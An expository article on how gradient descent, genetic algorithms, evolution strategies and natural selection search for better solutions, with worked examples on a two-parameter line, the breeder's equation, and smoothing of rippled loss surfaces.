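# Gradient descent compared with random mutation and selection: how each searches, and which goals each can reach

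## Two ways to improve a system by small changes

Gradient descent and mutation-selection search are general methods for improving a system through many small changes. In gradient descent, a computer works out which small change would reduce the system's errors fastest, then makes it. Mutation-selection search makes random changes and keeps the ones that improve the system, roughly as biological evolution does. Nearly all neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, learn by gradient descent.

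Gradient descent and random mutation with selection both start from a system that works to some degree and look for a nearby one that works better. This similarity can lead people to apply conclusions about one method to the other. For example, some people have long argued that certain biological traits cannot arise through a series of small, useful steps. If that were right, and if gradient descent were just a faster kind of evolution, there might be things, including some goals, that a neural network could never learn. Whether this inference holds depends on how each method chooses its next step.

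### Parameters, loss and slope

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. A straight line is a much smaller system of the same kind. It predicts y from x by the formula w₁x + w₂, and its two parameters form a parameter vector, (w₁, w₂), which we can treat as a point on a flat map. A large language model has billions of parameters, so its parameter vector is a point in a space with billions of dimensions, but the reasoning is the same.

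Training also needs a score. The loss is a single number for how badly a parameter vector performs, usually the average penalty over a set of examples with known answers. Suppose y should be 3 when x is 1, and 5 when x is 3. The line with parameters (1, 2) fits both examples. A search that starts at (0, 0) begins with a line that predicts 0 for both, missing by 3 and by 5. If the penalty is the square of the miss, the loss is (9 + 25) / 2 = 17. Fitness, the term from biology, is the same kind of score with the sign reversed, so lowering the loss is the same as raising the fitness.

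The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss at the current point, one per parameter. Raising w₁ from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss from 17 to about 16.82, a slope of −18. Raising w₂ by the same amount instead lowers it to about 16.92, a slope of −8. The gradient at (0, 0) is therefore (−18, −8). The loss rises fastest in that direction and falls fastest in the opposite direction, (18, 8).

### One step of gradient descent

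Each step computes the gradient of the loss on some examples, multiplies it by a step size η (also called the learning rate), and subtracts the result from the current parameter vector. This changes both parameters at once, each in proportion to its own slope. With η = 0.05, the line's parameters move from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.4), and the loss drops from 17 to 3.25.

Finding the slopes is the computationally demanding part. The obvious way is to nudge each parameter in turn and see how the loss changes. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* that this takes n + 1 evaluations for n parameters and gives only approximate slopes. A network with a billion parameters would need about a billion runs for a single step.

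Backpropagation computes all the slopes together. Take the second example, with x = 3 and y = 5, at the starting point (0, 0). A forward pass computes the loss in small operations and stores every result: w₁ times 3 is 0, adding w₂ gives a prediction of 0, subtracting 5 gives an error of −5, and squaring gives 25. A backward pass then goes through these operations in reverse, computing how fast the loss changes with each stored result. The loss changes with the error at a rate of 2 × (−5) = −10. The error changes one for one with the prediction, and the prediction changes one for one with w₂, so the slope for w₂ is −10. Because x is 3, the prediction changes three times as fast as w₁, so the slope for w₁ is −30. Both slopes use the same −10, which is computed only once. The same procedure gives slopes of −6 and −6 on the first example, and the average over the two examples is (−18, −8), as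 before.

This sharing of intermediate results makes large networks trainable. Gasnikov and colleagues give the general theorem, which Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky proved in the 1980s. If a program computes a function in T elementary operations, the function and its entire gradient can be computed in at most a constant multiple of T operations, and the constant does not depend on the number of parameters. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the constant is below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. The method uses more memory, because the backward pass needs all the stored results. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that networks trained this way could form useful new features, which earlier, simpler learning rules could not do.

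The gradient is the true slope for the examples used to compute it, apart from rounding error, but the path training takes is much less exact.

Training sets are too big to go through at every step, so engineers draw a random batch of examples and use the slope on that batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, gives a maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens (fragments of words) out of 33 trillion, or about one part in 350,000. A step that reduces the loss on one batch can increase the overall loss. For example, if the line starts at (2, 0), where the loss is 1, a step of size 0.05 using only the first example lowers the loss on that example from 1 to 0.64 but raises the loss on both examples together to 1.30. This is why Curtis and Scheinberg (2017), in *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning*,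 call SGD "not, strictly speaking, a descent method". The direction is right on average over batches, and the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size.

Each step also has a finite length, but the slope it follows is exact only at the starting point, so a step that is too long can raise the loss. With η = 0.2 instead of 0.05, the first step from (0, 0) lands at (3.6, 1.6), on the far side of the best line, and the loss rises from 17 to 29.8. On a bowl-shaped loss like this one, the search swings wider and wider once the strongest curvature (the rate at which the slope itself changes) exceeds 2/η. Here the strongest curvature is about 11.7, and 2/0.2 is 10. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes neural networks as typically training right at this threshold, in a regime called the edge of stability, where the parameters oscillate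 across the steepest directions without diverging, instead of moving smoothly downhill. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) also places a large part of training in this regime.

Finally, engineers rarely apply the raw gradient. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) note in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that most language-model pretraining uses Adam-style optimizers, which divide each parameter's recent average slope by the typical size of that slope. On a first step from (0, 0), slopes of −18 and −8 would then move both parameters by the same amount, so the step would no longer follow the steepest direction. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's directions. The DeepSeek model uses Muon for most of its parameters and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the rest. All of these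 optimizers still compute their updates from the gradient.

### One round of mutation and selection

A round of mutation and selection needs a parent vector, a mutation scale σ, and a way to score vectors, but no gradient. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, describes perhaps the simplest version. The parent produces M offspring, each a copy with a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ added to every parameter. If the best offspring scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent. Otherwise the parent stays.

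Here is one such round for the line, with three offspring and σ = 0.5. It starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 17. The random changes are plausible values for such a draw.

| Offspring | Change to (w₁, w₂) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.6, −0.2) | 9.16 |
| B | (−0.5, −0.1) | 28.26 |
| C | (+0.1, +0.7) | 10.42 |

A wins and becomes the new parent. Its second parameter has moved the wrong way, since the best line has w₂ = 2, but the score belongs to the vector as a whole, and the good change to w₁ carried the bad change to w₂ along with it. Gradient descent from the same point would have moved both parameters in the right direction. (Over many rounds such errors cancel if the mutations are small enough, as Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed.)

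The two methods also get very different amounts of information from the same amount of computation. Running the system once and scoring it yields one number, while backpropagation yields one number per parameter for a few times as much computation. However, selection works even when nobody knows how the score is produced. Backpropagation can't be used if the score comes from a laboratory measurement or somebody else's simulator, because there is no known chain of operations to work backwards through.

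People often use "evolution" loosely for several different procedures. A genetic algorithm (GA), the kind of search shown in the table, keeps the candidates that score best and discards the rest. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used one in *Deep Neuroevolution* to train networks with over four million parameters to play Atari video games. They kept a population of a thousand, used the top scorers as parents, and always carried over an unmodified copy of the best individual. Because luck affects game scores, they replayed the ten best candidates 30 times each before choosing that individual. Many genetic algorithms also mix the parameters of two parents, which is called crossover, but Such and colleagues left this step out for simplicity.

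An evolution strategy (ES), in the sense now common in machine learning, also uses the offspring that score badly. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, perturb the parameters many times, score every perturbed copy, and then move the original by the average of all the perturbations, each weighted by its score. The same three offspring have an average loss of 15.95. A did better than this by 6.79 and C by 5.53, while B did worse by 12.31. Weighting the three changes by these figures, averaging, and dividing by σ² gives roughly (14.4, 5.0), a fair estimate of the true downhill direction (18, 8). With a step size of 0.05, the line ends up near (0.72, 0.25), with a loss of about 5.4. B, the worst of the three, contributes more than half of the change in w₁, because a change that does badly suggests that the opposite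 change would do well.

Such and colleagues therefore count ES as a gradient-based method and use "gradient-free" only for the GA. But ES never computes a derivative, and it needs many samples. Salimans and colleagues used up to 1,440 parallel workers, and Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, raised the population above a million to train a language model. The names are also confused in the older literature, where the scheme that Whitelam calls a genetic algorithm appears in the classical theory of evolution strategies.

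Natural selection in living populations differs from both algorithms. Nobody computes a score. An organism's fitness is its success in leaving descendants, which depends on the climate, predators and what its neighbours are doing, so the target can shift during the search. Genomes are strings of discrete letters, so fitness has no gradient in the strict sense. Sexual reproduction shuffles mutations into new combinations. In a small population, a slightly harmful mutation can spread by luck, which the GA in the table would never allow if it scored its candidates accurately. A theorem about genetic algorithms applies to biology only to the extent that we can justify ignoring these differences.

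### What small steps can reach

Since the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the image in 1932, biologists have pictured fitness as height on a landscape, with populations climbing towards the peaks. A fitness valley is a region of worse scores between the current point and a better one. (Plotted as loss, the same region is a ridge.)

In a hypothetical system with a single parameter w, the loss is 1 at w = 0 and rises in both directions. It climbs to 3 at w = 1, drops below 1 only after w = 1.5, and reaches 0 at w = 2. Gradient descent with short steps stays at w = 0, because the slope there is zero and any small displacement leads straight back. A GA with σ = 0.5 crosses the barrier if a mutation exceeds three standard deviations in the right direction, which takes about 740 tries on average. With σ = 0.1, the same jump is fifteen standard deviations, and the odds are around one in 10⁵⁰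 per try.

The second GA could cross the valley in principle but never will in practice, so a useful definition of reachability has to include probability and time. A state is reachable by a given search from a given start if the search has a non-negligible probability of arriving there in realistic time.

A plateau is a region where small changes don't affect the score, so the gradient is zero. Curtis and Scheinberg discuss a common case, a classifier whose loss counts its wrong answers. A slight change to the parameters usually changes none of the answers, so the count stays the same. The standard remedy is to use a smoother loss that also measures how far off each answer is. Gradient descent stops on a plateau, but a GA under Whitelam's rule keeps moving, because an offspring that ties with its parent replaces it. It drifts at random until a mutation improves the score.

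Neither search is strictly limited to small improvements. The simple GA never accepts a worse score, but only probability limits how far it can jump. SGD usually takes short steps, but it accepts a worse overall score whenever the batch or the step size produces one. Biologists who debate irreducible complexity, the claimed property of a system that stops working if it loses any one part, have in mind a search that takes only small steps and never accepts a worse score.

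The question is whether there are end states that a search advancing by small improvements cannot reach, and whether the answer depends on how the search chooses its steps. The one-parameter valley suggests that it may, because two GAs that differed only in σ had very different chances of success. Even if random mutation were shown to be unable to get from one design to another, gradient descent might still be able to do so from the same starting point.

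## Why selection among small mutations follows the gradient on average

If a genetic algorithm's mutations are small enough, its average step points in the same direction as a gradient descent step, even though the algorithm never computes a slope.

### Splitting a mutation into two parts

Wherever the gradient isn't zero, there is one steepest downhill direction. We can split any mutation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Offspring A, the winner in the earlier table, had the mutation (+0.6, −0.2). The steepest downhill direction at (0, 0) is (18, 8), or (0.91, 0.41) scaled to length 1, so A's mutation goes 0.47 downhill and 0.43 sideways.

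If a mutation is small, only the part of it along the downhill direction changes the loss noticeably. The loss falls by about the distance moved downhill times the steepness. The steepness is the length of the gradient, which is 19.7 here. For A, the predicted drop is 9.2, but the actual drop was 7.84 because the surface curves and A's mutation was large. With a mutation one tenth the size, the predicted drop is 0.92 and the actual drop is 0.906, so the error shrinks from about 15% to 1.5%.

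Selection depends only on the loss, which small mutations change only through their downhill part. Each parameter's change is drawn independently from the same bell curve, so a mutation's downhill and sideways parts are statistically independent. A winning offspring's mutation probably had a large downhill part, but its sideways part is still as likely to point one way as the other. Over many repetitions from the same point, the sideways parts average to zero, so the average winning mutation points downhill.

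The simplest case is hill climbing, where the parent has one offspring at a time and the offspring replaces it unless the loss goes up. The downhill component of the mutation is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Half the time it is negative, and the offspring is discarded. Counting those trials as zero movement, the average movement per trial is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, straight downhill.

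This drift is hard to see in any single step. With a million parameters, the sideways part of a mutation has a length of about 1,000σ, while a successful mutation moves only about 0.8σ downhill on average, so each accepted step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. But random sideways movements partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of trials, while the total downhill movement grows in proportion to the number of trials. If the slope kept the same direction, the downhill total would exceed the sideways total after roughly three million trials.

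### How the acceptance rule sets the step size

Whitelam and colleagues calculated the average step for two acceptance rules. The more lenient one is the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles at a given temperature. It always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises the loss by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU). Here β is an inverse temperature, and a higher β makes the rule less likely to accept mutations that raise the loss.

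If the rule accepted everything, the parameters would wander at random and the average movement would be zero. Rejecting some of the uphill mutations leaves a net movement downhill. For small mutations, the share of rejections is proportional to how much the loss would have risen, and therefore to the steepness. A slope that is twice as steep produces twice as many rejections and a net movement twice as long. Averaged over the noise, the change per trial is

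−(βσ²/2) × gradient,

which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Each trial also adds random noise with variance σ² to every parameter.

At zero temperature, where β is infinite, the rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss, however slightly. This is hill climbing again. Steepness no longer affects how many mutations fail, since half of them point uphill on a gentle slope and on a steep one. The average change per trial becomes

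−(σ/√(2π)) × gradient / (length of gradient),

and the noise variance falls to σ²/2, because half the mutations never happen. This is called normalized gradient descent. It follows the same direction as gradient descent, but its steps don't get shorter as the slope flattens. For the line at (0, 0) with σ = 0.01, the average change per trial is about (0.0036, 0.0016).

Whitelam and colleagues tested this on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. The largest had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. They ran hill climbing 100 times from the same starting network, and the runs ended up scattered around the solution that gradient descent found. Averaging each parameter over the 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. At finite temperature the noise was much stronger, so single runs looked little like gradient descent, and the agreement appeared only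 in the average of 1,000 runs.

The theory describes the average over many runs, but someone who trains a network by mutation gets one run. Its parameters can be far from those of gradient descent even when the theory holds perfectly. The loss is more consistent between runs, since most of the scatter is in directions that have little effect on it. According to Whitelam, the number of runs needed to estimate the average parameters grows with the number of parameters, but the number needed to estimate the average loss does not.

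### What more offspring add

The genetic algorithm in the earlier table had three offspring per round. With M offspring, the winner is the one whose mutation went furthest downhill, so the average step depends on how large the largest of M bell-curve numbers tends to be. Whitelam shows that the search still follows normalized gradient descent, with σ/√(2π) replaced by c·σ. The coefficient c is

c = M ∫₀^∞ u φ(u) Φ(u)^(M−1) du,

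where φ is the bell curve and Φ(u) is the probability that a bell-curve number falls below u. Inside the integral, φ(u) is the chance that a given offspring lands a distance u downhill (in units of σ), and Φ(u)^(M−1) is the chance that all the others do worse. The integral starts at zero because the parent survives if every offspring is worse.

The coefficient grows very slowly, approaching √(2 ln M) for large M, because extreme values of a bell curve are so rare that many more draws raise the maximum only a little.

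| Offspring per generation (M) | Coefficient c | Progress per generation, relative to hill climbing | Progress per evaluation, relative to hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5.1 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.1 | 0.008 |

With 30 offspring, each generation makes about 5.1 times as much progress as hill climbing but uses 30 times as many evaluations, so progress per evaluation is about 0.17 times as much. The large-M formula would give 6.5 times as much progress per generation, which is too high for a population this small. A large population saves time if many computers can score the offspring in parallel. On a single computer, with mutations this small, testing one offspring at a time is most efficient.

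This algorithm only has to identify the best offspring. How much better it is than the others doesn't matter, and the algorithm doesn't average the offspring together the way evolution strategies do to estimate a gradient.

### The price of moving sideways

Real loss surfaces curve, unlike the flat slope assumed so far, so the sideways part of a mutation can do harm. In a valley with steep walls, a random sideways step climbs a wall and raises the loss. A search that mutates every parameter at once steps sideways in every direction at once.

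For hill climbing, Whitelam writes the average change in loss per trial as

−(σ/√(2π)) × (length of gradient) + (σ²/4) × (sum of curvatures).

The first term is the downhill progress from before. The second is the cost of the random movement, added up over all directions. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Doubling σ doubles the progress but quadruples the cost, so there is a best mutation scale between too timid and too wild. At that scale the loss falls per trial by

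(length of gradient)² / (2π × sum of curvatures).

Gradient descent doesn't pay for every direction. Its step size is limited only by the sharpest one, since a step that is too long overshoots there first. With the safe step size of 1 divided by the largest curvature, each step lowers the loss by about (length of gradient)² / (largest curvature), or at worst half of that. Dividing one rate by the other gives

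slowdown = 2π × (sum of curvatures) / (largest curvature).

The ratio on the right is the effective rank of the Hessian. It weights each direction by its curvature relative to the largest, so a direction with a hundredth of the largest curvature counts as a hundredth of a direction. The two-parameter line has curvatures of about 11.7 and 0.3, so its effective rank is 1.03, and hill climbing should be about 6.5 times slower than gradient descent.

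The formula gives very different answers for two networks of the same size. Suppose first that a network has a million parameters and its loss curves equally in all directions, so its effective rank is one million. Hill climbing is then about 6.3 million times slower than gradient descent. (An exact calculation gives 4.9 million. The estimate is slightly too high because it ignores that selection also rejects some of the mutations that curvature has made harmful.) In this case, progress per trial falls in proportion to the number of parameters, which is the traditional argument against genetic algorithms in large networks.

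Now suppose the curvatures fall off as k^−1.3, where k is the rank from sharpest to flattest. The second direction has 0.41 times the curvature of the first, and the third has 0.24 times. The sum of the curvatures never exceeds about 3.9 times the largest, however many directions there are. The slowdown is therefore about 25 for both a million and a billion parameters, since nearly all of the sideways movement is in directions so flat that it does no harm.

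Neural networks seem to resemble the second case more than the first. Whitelam cites measurements in which the exponent lies between about 0.8 and 1.3. At 0.8, the least favourable end of that range, the same formula gives a slowdown of roughly 470 for a million parameters and 2,000 for a billion, because the sum of curvatures keeps growing with the size of the network. Both figures are still far below the millions expected from a simple parameter count.

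These figures treat one scored mutation as equal to one gradient step. Computing a gradient takes a few times as long as computing a score, so the gap in computing time is somewhat smaller, perhaps tenfold in the favourable case. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the genetic algorithm uses the best σ at every point, and it compares the algorithm with plain gradient descent instead of the faster optimizers that engineers use.

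The formula also assumes that the Hessian is fixed and positive definite, which means that the surface curves upwards in every direction, with constant curvature. Whitelam confirmed the scaling in simulations over five orders of magnitude in size, but on artificial surfaces built to satisfy this assumption. The surfaces of real networks curve downwards in some directions, and their curvature changes during training. Whitelam therefore calls the slowdown a scaling argument, which explains how mutation could plausibly train very large networks. The argument estimates progress per step but does not guarantee how long a search takes to reach a good solution.

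### Where the correspondence breaks down

The derivation treats the loss as linear over the distance of a typical mutation. This approximation is accurate when the gradient's length is much greater than σ times the largest curvature. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the gradient had a length of 19.7 and the product was 5.8, so the approximation was rough. With σ = 0.01, the product is 0.12, and the approximation is good until the search is close to the best line.

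Selection stops following the gradient near critical points, where the gradient vanishes. These include minima and saddle points, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others. In Whitelam's 241-parameter network, with five offspring per generation, the average loss closely followed normalized gradient descent until the gradient shrank to about σ times the curvature. Near a minimum, a search with fixed σ slows because almost every mutation overshoots. It can keep its pace only by shrinking σ along with the gradient.

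The difference can favour mutation at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent without noise would stay put. Selection compares actual losses, so it can detect that some mutations of finite size lower the loss by moving in a direction that curves downwards, even though the gradient contains no information about that curvature.

Whitelam and colleagues describe four regimes as the mutation size σ increases. Tiny mutations reproduce noisy gradient descent, and somewhat larger ones approximate gradient descent with finite steps. With still larger mutations, the search follows a different path, but learning can continue. Beyond that, nearly every mutation is harmful, and learning stops on any realistic timescale. The boundaries between these regimes depend on the network and the task. A researcher can find the first boundary without computing any gradients, by running the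 search at several small values of σ and checking whether the learning curves coincide once time is rescaled. In the third regime, mutations may jump across valleys, and the gradient no longer indicates where the search can go.

### From algorithms to natural selection

The same geometry applies to a stripped-down version of natural selection. Suppose a parent leaves one perfect clone and one mutated clone, and only one of the two founds the next generation. The fitter clone has the better chance, but luck plays a part. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, nothing in this model distinguishes any sideways direction from its opposite, so the average successful mutation has to point along the fitness gradient. The proof works for any selection rule in which greater fitness means a better chance of winning. It rests on six assumptions:

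- The fitness function stays fixed.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers of constant length.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population consists of one parent or its two offspring.
- Each offspring has one parent, so genomes never mix.

None of these is strictly true of living things. A second version of the proof drops the last two and allows a large population that exchanges genes. It assumes instead that genes eventually mix throughout the population, so each mutation either spreads to every member or dies out. This assumption excludes the formation of new species.

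If mutation favours some directions, the average step tilts towards them. If fitness depends on the rest of the population, the process is more like training a program against copies of itself than descending a fixed loss.

Selection among small mutations and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) both follow the gradient on average, but they are not equivalent. SGD's noise comes from the choice of data. For the line at (0, 0), the slopes on the two examples differ from their average by (12, 2) and (−12, −2), so all the noise lies along a single direction, and the errors in the two parameters always have the same sign. At the best line, (1, 2), both examples fit perfectly and the noise disappears. Mutation noise is equally strong in every direction and doesn't disappear anywhere. Step length also depends on the gradient differently under the two methods. Finally, the proof covers only infinitesimal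 steps, whereas SGD is useful in practice largely because it works with fairly long ones.

A search that can only compare scores within a tiny neighbourhood, and has no built-in preference for any direction, has only the gradient to guide it, so the result is not very surprising. If following the gradient on average were enough to make a search gradient descent, almost every local search would qualify.

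Gradient-based optimizers also differ in such details. Adam rescales each parameter's step, and momentum methods carry over part of the previous step, yet people treat them all as one family. Selection could belong to that family too. Its noise could even resemble SGD's if each generation were exposed to a random sample of environments, just as each training step uses a random batch of data.

The differences in noise don't matter if we only want to know which way a search tends to move on a smooth slope, and the proof answers that question. But they may be decisive for which end states the search can reach, because noise and step length determine whether it leaves a poor solution and which of several good ones it finds. The proof removes both by considering only the average of infinitely small steps, so we can't use it to transfer a claim about what evolution cannot reach to a network trained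 by SGD.

### The breeder's equation

Biologists had a gradient formula for selection long before anyone compared selection with neural networks. Animal and plant breeders predict the result of selection by multiplying a trait's heritability by the selection differential. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation due to inherited differences whose effects add up, and the selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If the chosen cows give 10 litres more milk than the herd average and heritability is 0.4, their daughters should exceed the old average by 4 litres.

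As *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* sets out, the same prediction can take the form of genetic variance times the slope of relative fitness against the trait. For several traits at once it becomes

change in mean traits = G × β.

G is a table (a matrix) of the traits' genetic variances and covariances, and β is the list of slopes, one per trait. In the biologist Russell Lande's version, β is the gradient of the logarithm of the population's mean fitness, as *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* explains. The equation therefore describes a gradient step, with the population's genetic variation as the learning rate.

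Because G is a matrix, the population needn't move straight up the fitness gradient. Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and selection favours an increase in the first (slope 1) and a decrease in the second (slope −0.5). The first trait then rises by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the second rises by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even though selection favours a decrease. The population still gains fitness overall, but the genetic correlation between the traits changes the direction in which it moves. Mutation-selection algorithms can show a simpler form of this effect. Whitelam and colleagues note that if each parameter has its own mutation scale, each gets its own learning rate under the finite-temperature rule.

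The derivation for genetic algorithms follows one parent and averages over hypothetical repetitions. The breeder's equation instead describes the mean of a large population within a single generation, so the averaging happens across the population. Selection in such a population can also act on existing variation, without waiting for new mutations.

Like gradient descent, the equation takes finite steps that can overshoot. Ridenhour (2026) proved in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* that a fitness peak is stable if the largest genetic variance in any direction is at most 2/L, where L is the sharpest curvature of log fitness near the peak. Gradient descent becomes unstable at the same threshold, with step size in place of genetic variance. With one trait, the population's distance from the peak is multiplied each generation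 by 1 minus the product of the variance and the curvature. If that product is 0.5, the distance halves. If it is 1.7, the population jumps past the peak but still settles on it, and if it is 2.2, the population lands further away each generation.

Overshooting is probably uncommon in nature. Ridenhour also shows that it can't occur in the standard model of selection towards an optimum, where a population covers only a fraction of the remaining distance in each generation. If genetic variation in some direction runs out too quickly, the population instead stalls before it reaches the peak.

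The equation is less reliable for predicting evolution in wild populations. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that it assumes an infinite sexual population and traits shaped by very many genes of tiny effect. Biologists often observe no change where they expected some, or a change in the opposite direction, because the traits they measured are correlated with others they did not measure. Even if the equation is correct, its prediction can be wrong when β and G leave out something relevant.

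### Deriving optimizers from evolution

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) argues in the other direction, from population genetics to the optimizers used in machine learning. Grimmer accepts the mathematics of Whitelam and colleagues but calls their 2021 result "scientifically inert for the evolutionary biologist", because its acceptance rule and temperature come from physics. Grimmer starts instead from the Price equation, an identity in which selection changes a population's average genotype by the covariance between genotype and relative fitness. When the population is tightly clustered, this covariance is approximately the variance in genotype times the gradient of log fitness.

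In this model, the descendants of a single individual start with no variation, so selection has no effect at first. Mutation then adds variance μ² in every generation, and the average genotype climbs faster and faster. Eventually the descendants are so spread out that one gradient can't describe the slope at all their positions. To keep the calculation manageable, Grimmer repeatedly picks a random subgroup with less variance and follows only that subgroup. Choosing at random adds noise to the path. For consistency, the variance of this noise must equal the variance added by mutation minus any increase in the variance of the group being followed. If the group's variance stays constant, the noise has variance μ² per generation.

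With this noise added, SGD and several more elaborate optimizers become valid simulations of a lineage in an asexual population, though Adam first needs a change to its momentum term. In the model, fitness can also vary between generations as the environment changes, and the gradient varies with it. This variation supplies the sampling noise that the simpler proof lacked. The result still requires asexual reproduction, fitness that doesn't depend on what others do, and groups small enough for the log-fitness surface to look simple around them.

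In this derivation, a single training run follows one noisy gradient path, which corresponds to one lineage picked at random. The whole population consists of all such lineages, weighted by how well each has reproduced, so a lineage that finds much higher fitness eventually makes up most of the population. Grimmer illustrates this with a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness and whose only exit leads to higher fitness. The population gets out as soon as its fastest lineage does, while a typical lineage may wander for much longer. Even when evolution and gradient descent take the same average steps, a large population can therefore reach places that a single run of SGD would be unlikely to find in the same number of steps.

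## Evolution strategies and the gradient of a smoothed objective

If the random perturbations in an evolution strategy (ES) are tiny, their score-weighted average estimates the ordinary gradient. If they are larger, it estimates the gradient of the average loss over randomly perturbed copies of the parameters. This smoothed loss can have its minima in different places from the original loss, so ES can get past points where gradient descent gets stuck, but it can also miss solutions that gradient descent would find.

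### The average loss over a cloud

Let f(θ) be the loss at the parameter vector θ, and let ε be a list of independent bell-curve numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one per parameter. A perturbed copy is θ + σε, where σ is the mutation scale. The smoothed objective is the average loss of such copies,

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)],

where E stands for the average over all possible draws of ε.

To find the gradient of J, write z for the position where a copy lands. J adds up the loss f(z) over all positions, each weighted by the probability density p of a copy landing there. Moving θ shifts the cloud and so changes these probabilities, but the loss at each position stays the same. We therefore only need to differentiate p. For a bell curve centred on θ, p is proportional to exp(−|z − θ|²/2σ²), and its gradient with respect to θ is p × (z − θ)/σ². Since z − θ = σε, this gives

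∇J(θ) = E[f(z)(z − θ)]/σ² = E[f(θ + σε) ε]/σ.

The right-hand side contains only losses and perturbations, so a computer can estimate it by scoring randomly perturbed copies. Earlier, this rule gave (14.4, 5.0) from three offspring, after their average loss was subtracted from each loss.

The derivation never differentiates f, so f can have jumps. Suppose the loss is 1 when x is below 0 and 0 otherwise, as when a classifier with a single example gets it wrong or right. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent cannot move. The smoothed loss falls gradually from 1 to 0 as x increases. With σ = 0.3, its slope at x = −0.3 is −0.81, which is large enough for gradient descent to use.

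At x = −3, ten standard deviations from the jump, the slope of J is around 10⁻²² in size, and no realistic number of copies would include one that lands on the far side. Smoothing spreads the signal from a jump over only a few σ, so a wide plateau stays flat in practice. Salimans and colleagues had a similar problem with some Atari games, where the perturbed networks tended to take one action regardless of what was on the screen, which gave the search too little information. Adding a normalization step that made the networks more sensitive to their input solved the problem for most games.

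If f does have derivatives, there is a second formula for the same gradient, which Tang, Choromanski and Kucukelbir (2020), in *Variance Reduction for Evolutionary Strategies via Structured Control Variates*, combine with the first to reduce noise:

∇J(θ) = E[∇f(θ + σε)].

This is the average of the ordinary gradients at the perturbed points. Gradient descent could therefore minimize the smoothed objective too, by perturbing the parameters before computing each gradient with backpropagation. But the second formula fails for the loss with a jump. Every copy has a slope of zero, so the average is zero, although the true slope of J at x = −0.3 is −0.81.

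### When ES follows the ordinary gradient

For small σ, we can approximate the loss of a copy by its value, slope and curvature at the centre:

f(θ + σε) ≈ f(θ) + σ ∇f·ε + (σ²/2) ε·Hε,

where H is the Hessian. When we average over ε, the middle term disappears because ε has mean zero. In the last term, only the diagonal entries of H survive, because the entries of ε are independent and each has a mean square of 1. The result is

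J(θ) ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) × (sum of curvatures).

The sum of curvatures (the trace of the Hessian), which made sideways mutations harmful in hill climbing, here penalizes sharp regions. The ES step follows the ordinary gradient plus σ²/2 times the gradient of this sum.

On a purely quadratic loss, such as the one for the straight line, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the extra part is zero and the average ES step is exactly the gradient, however large σ is. On other surfaces, ES tends towards flatter regions. If a network has two minima with curvatures that sum to 1,000 and 10, then with σ = 0.02 the penalties are 0.2 and 0.002. The flatter minimum therefore has the lower smoothed loss unless the sharper one's original loss is about 0.2 lower. A sum of 1,000 isn't extreme for a large network, since a million parameters with an average curvature of 0.001 would reach it.

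### A bowl with ripples

The loss f(x) = x²/2 − 0.2 cos(10x) is a bowl with small ripples. Its slope is x + 2 sin(10x). The ripples change the slope by at most 2 in either direction, so they can cancel the bowl's slope only where |x| is at most 2. Within that range, the loss has a global minimum of −0.2 at x = 0 and six other local minima at about ±0.60, ±1.19 and ±1.78. Gradient descent with short steps from x = 3 stops at 1.78, where the loss is 1.48.

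Smoothing raises the bowl by a constant σ²/2 without changing its shape. It multiplies the ripple's height by e^(−50σ²), because copies spread over a whole ripple land on both crests and troughs, which largely cancel in the average.

| Mutation scale σ | Share of ripple left | Traps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.011 | 0 |

With σ = 0.3, the exponent is −4.5, and the smoothed loss has a single minimum at 0. The last of the other local minima disappears when σ reaches about 0.17, roughly a quarter of the distance between ripples. An evolution strategy with σ = 0.05 would get stuck much as gradient descent does.

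The approximation based on curvature is unreliable for larger values of σ. At x = 0, where the curvature is 21, it gives an increase in loss of 0.026 for σ = 0.05, close to the true increase of 0.025. For σ = 0.3 it gives 0.95, but the true increase is only 0.24, because the copies spread well beyond the ripple whose curvature it uses.

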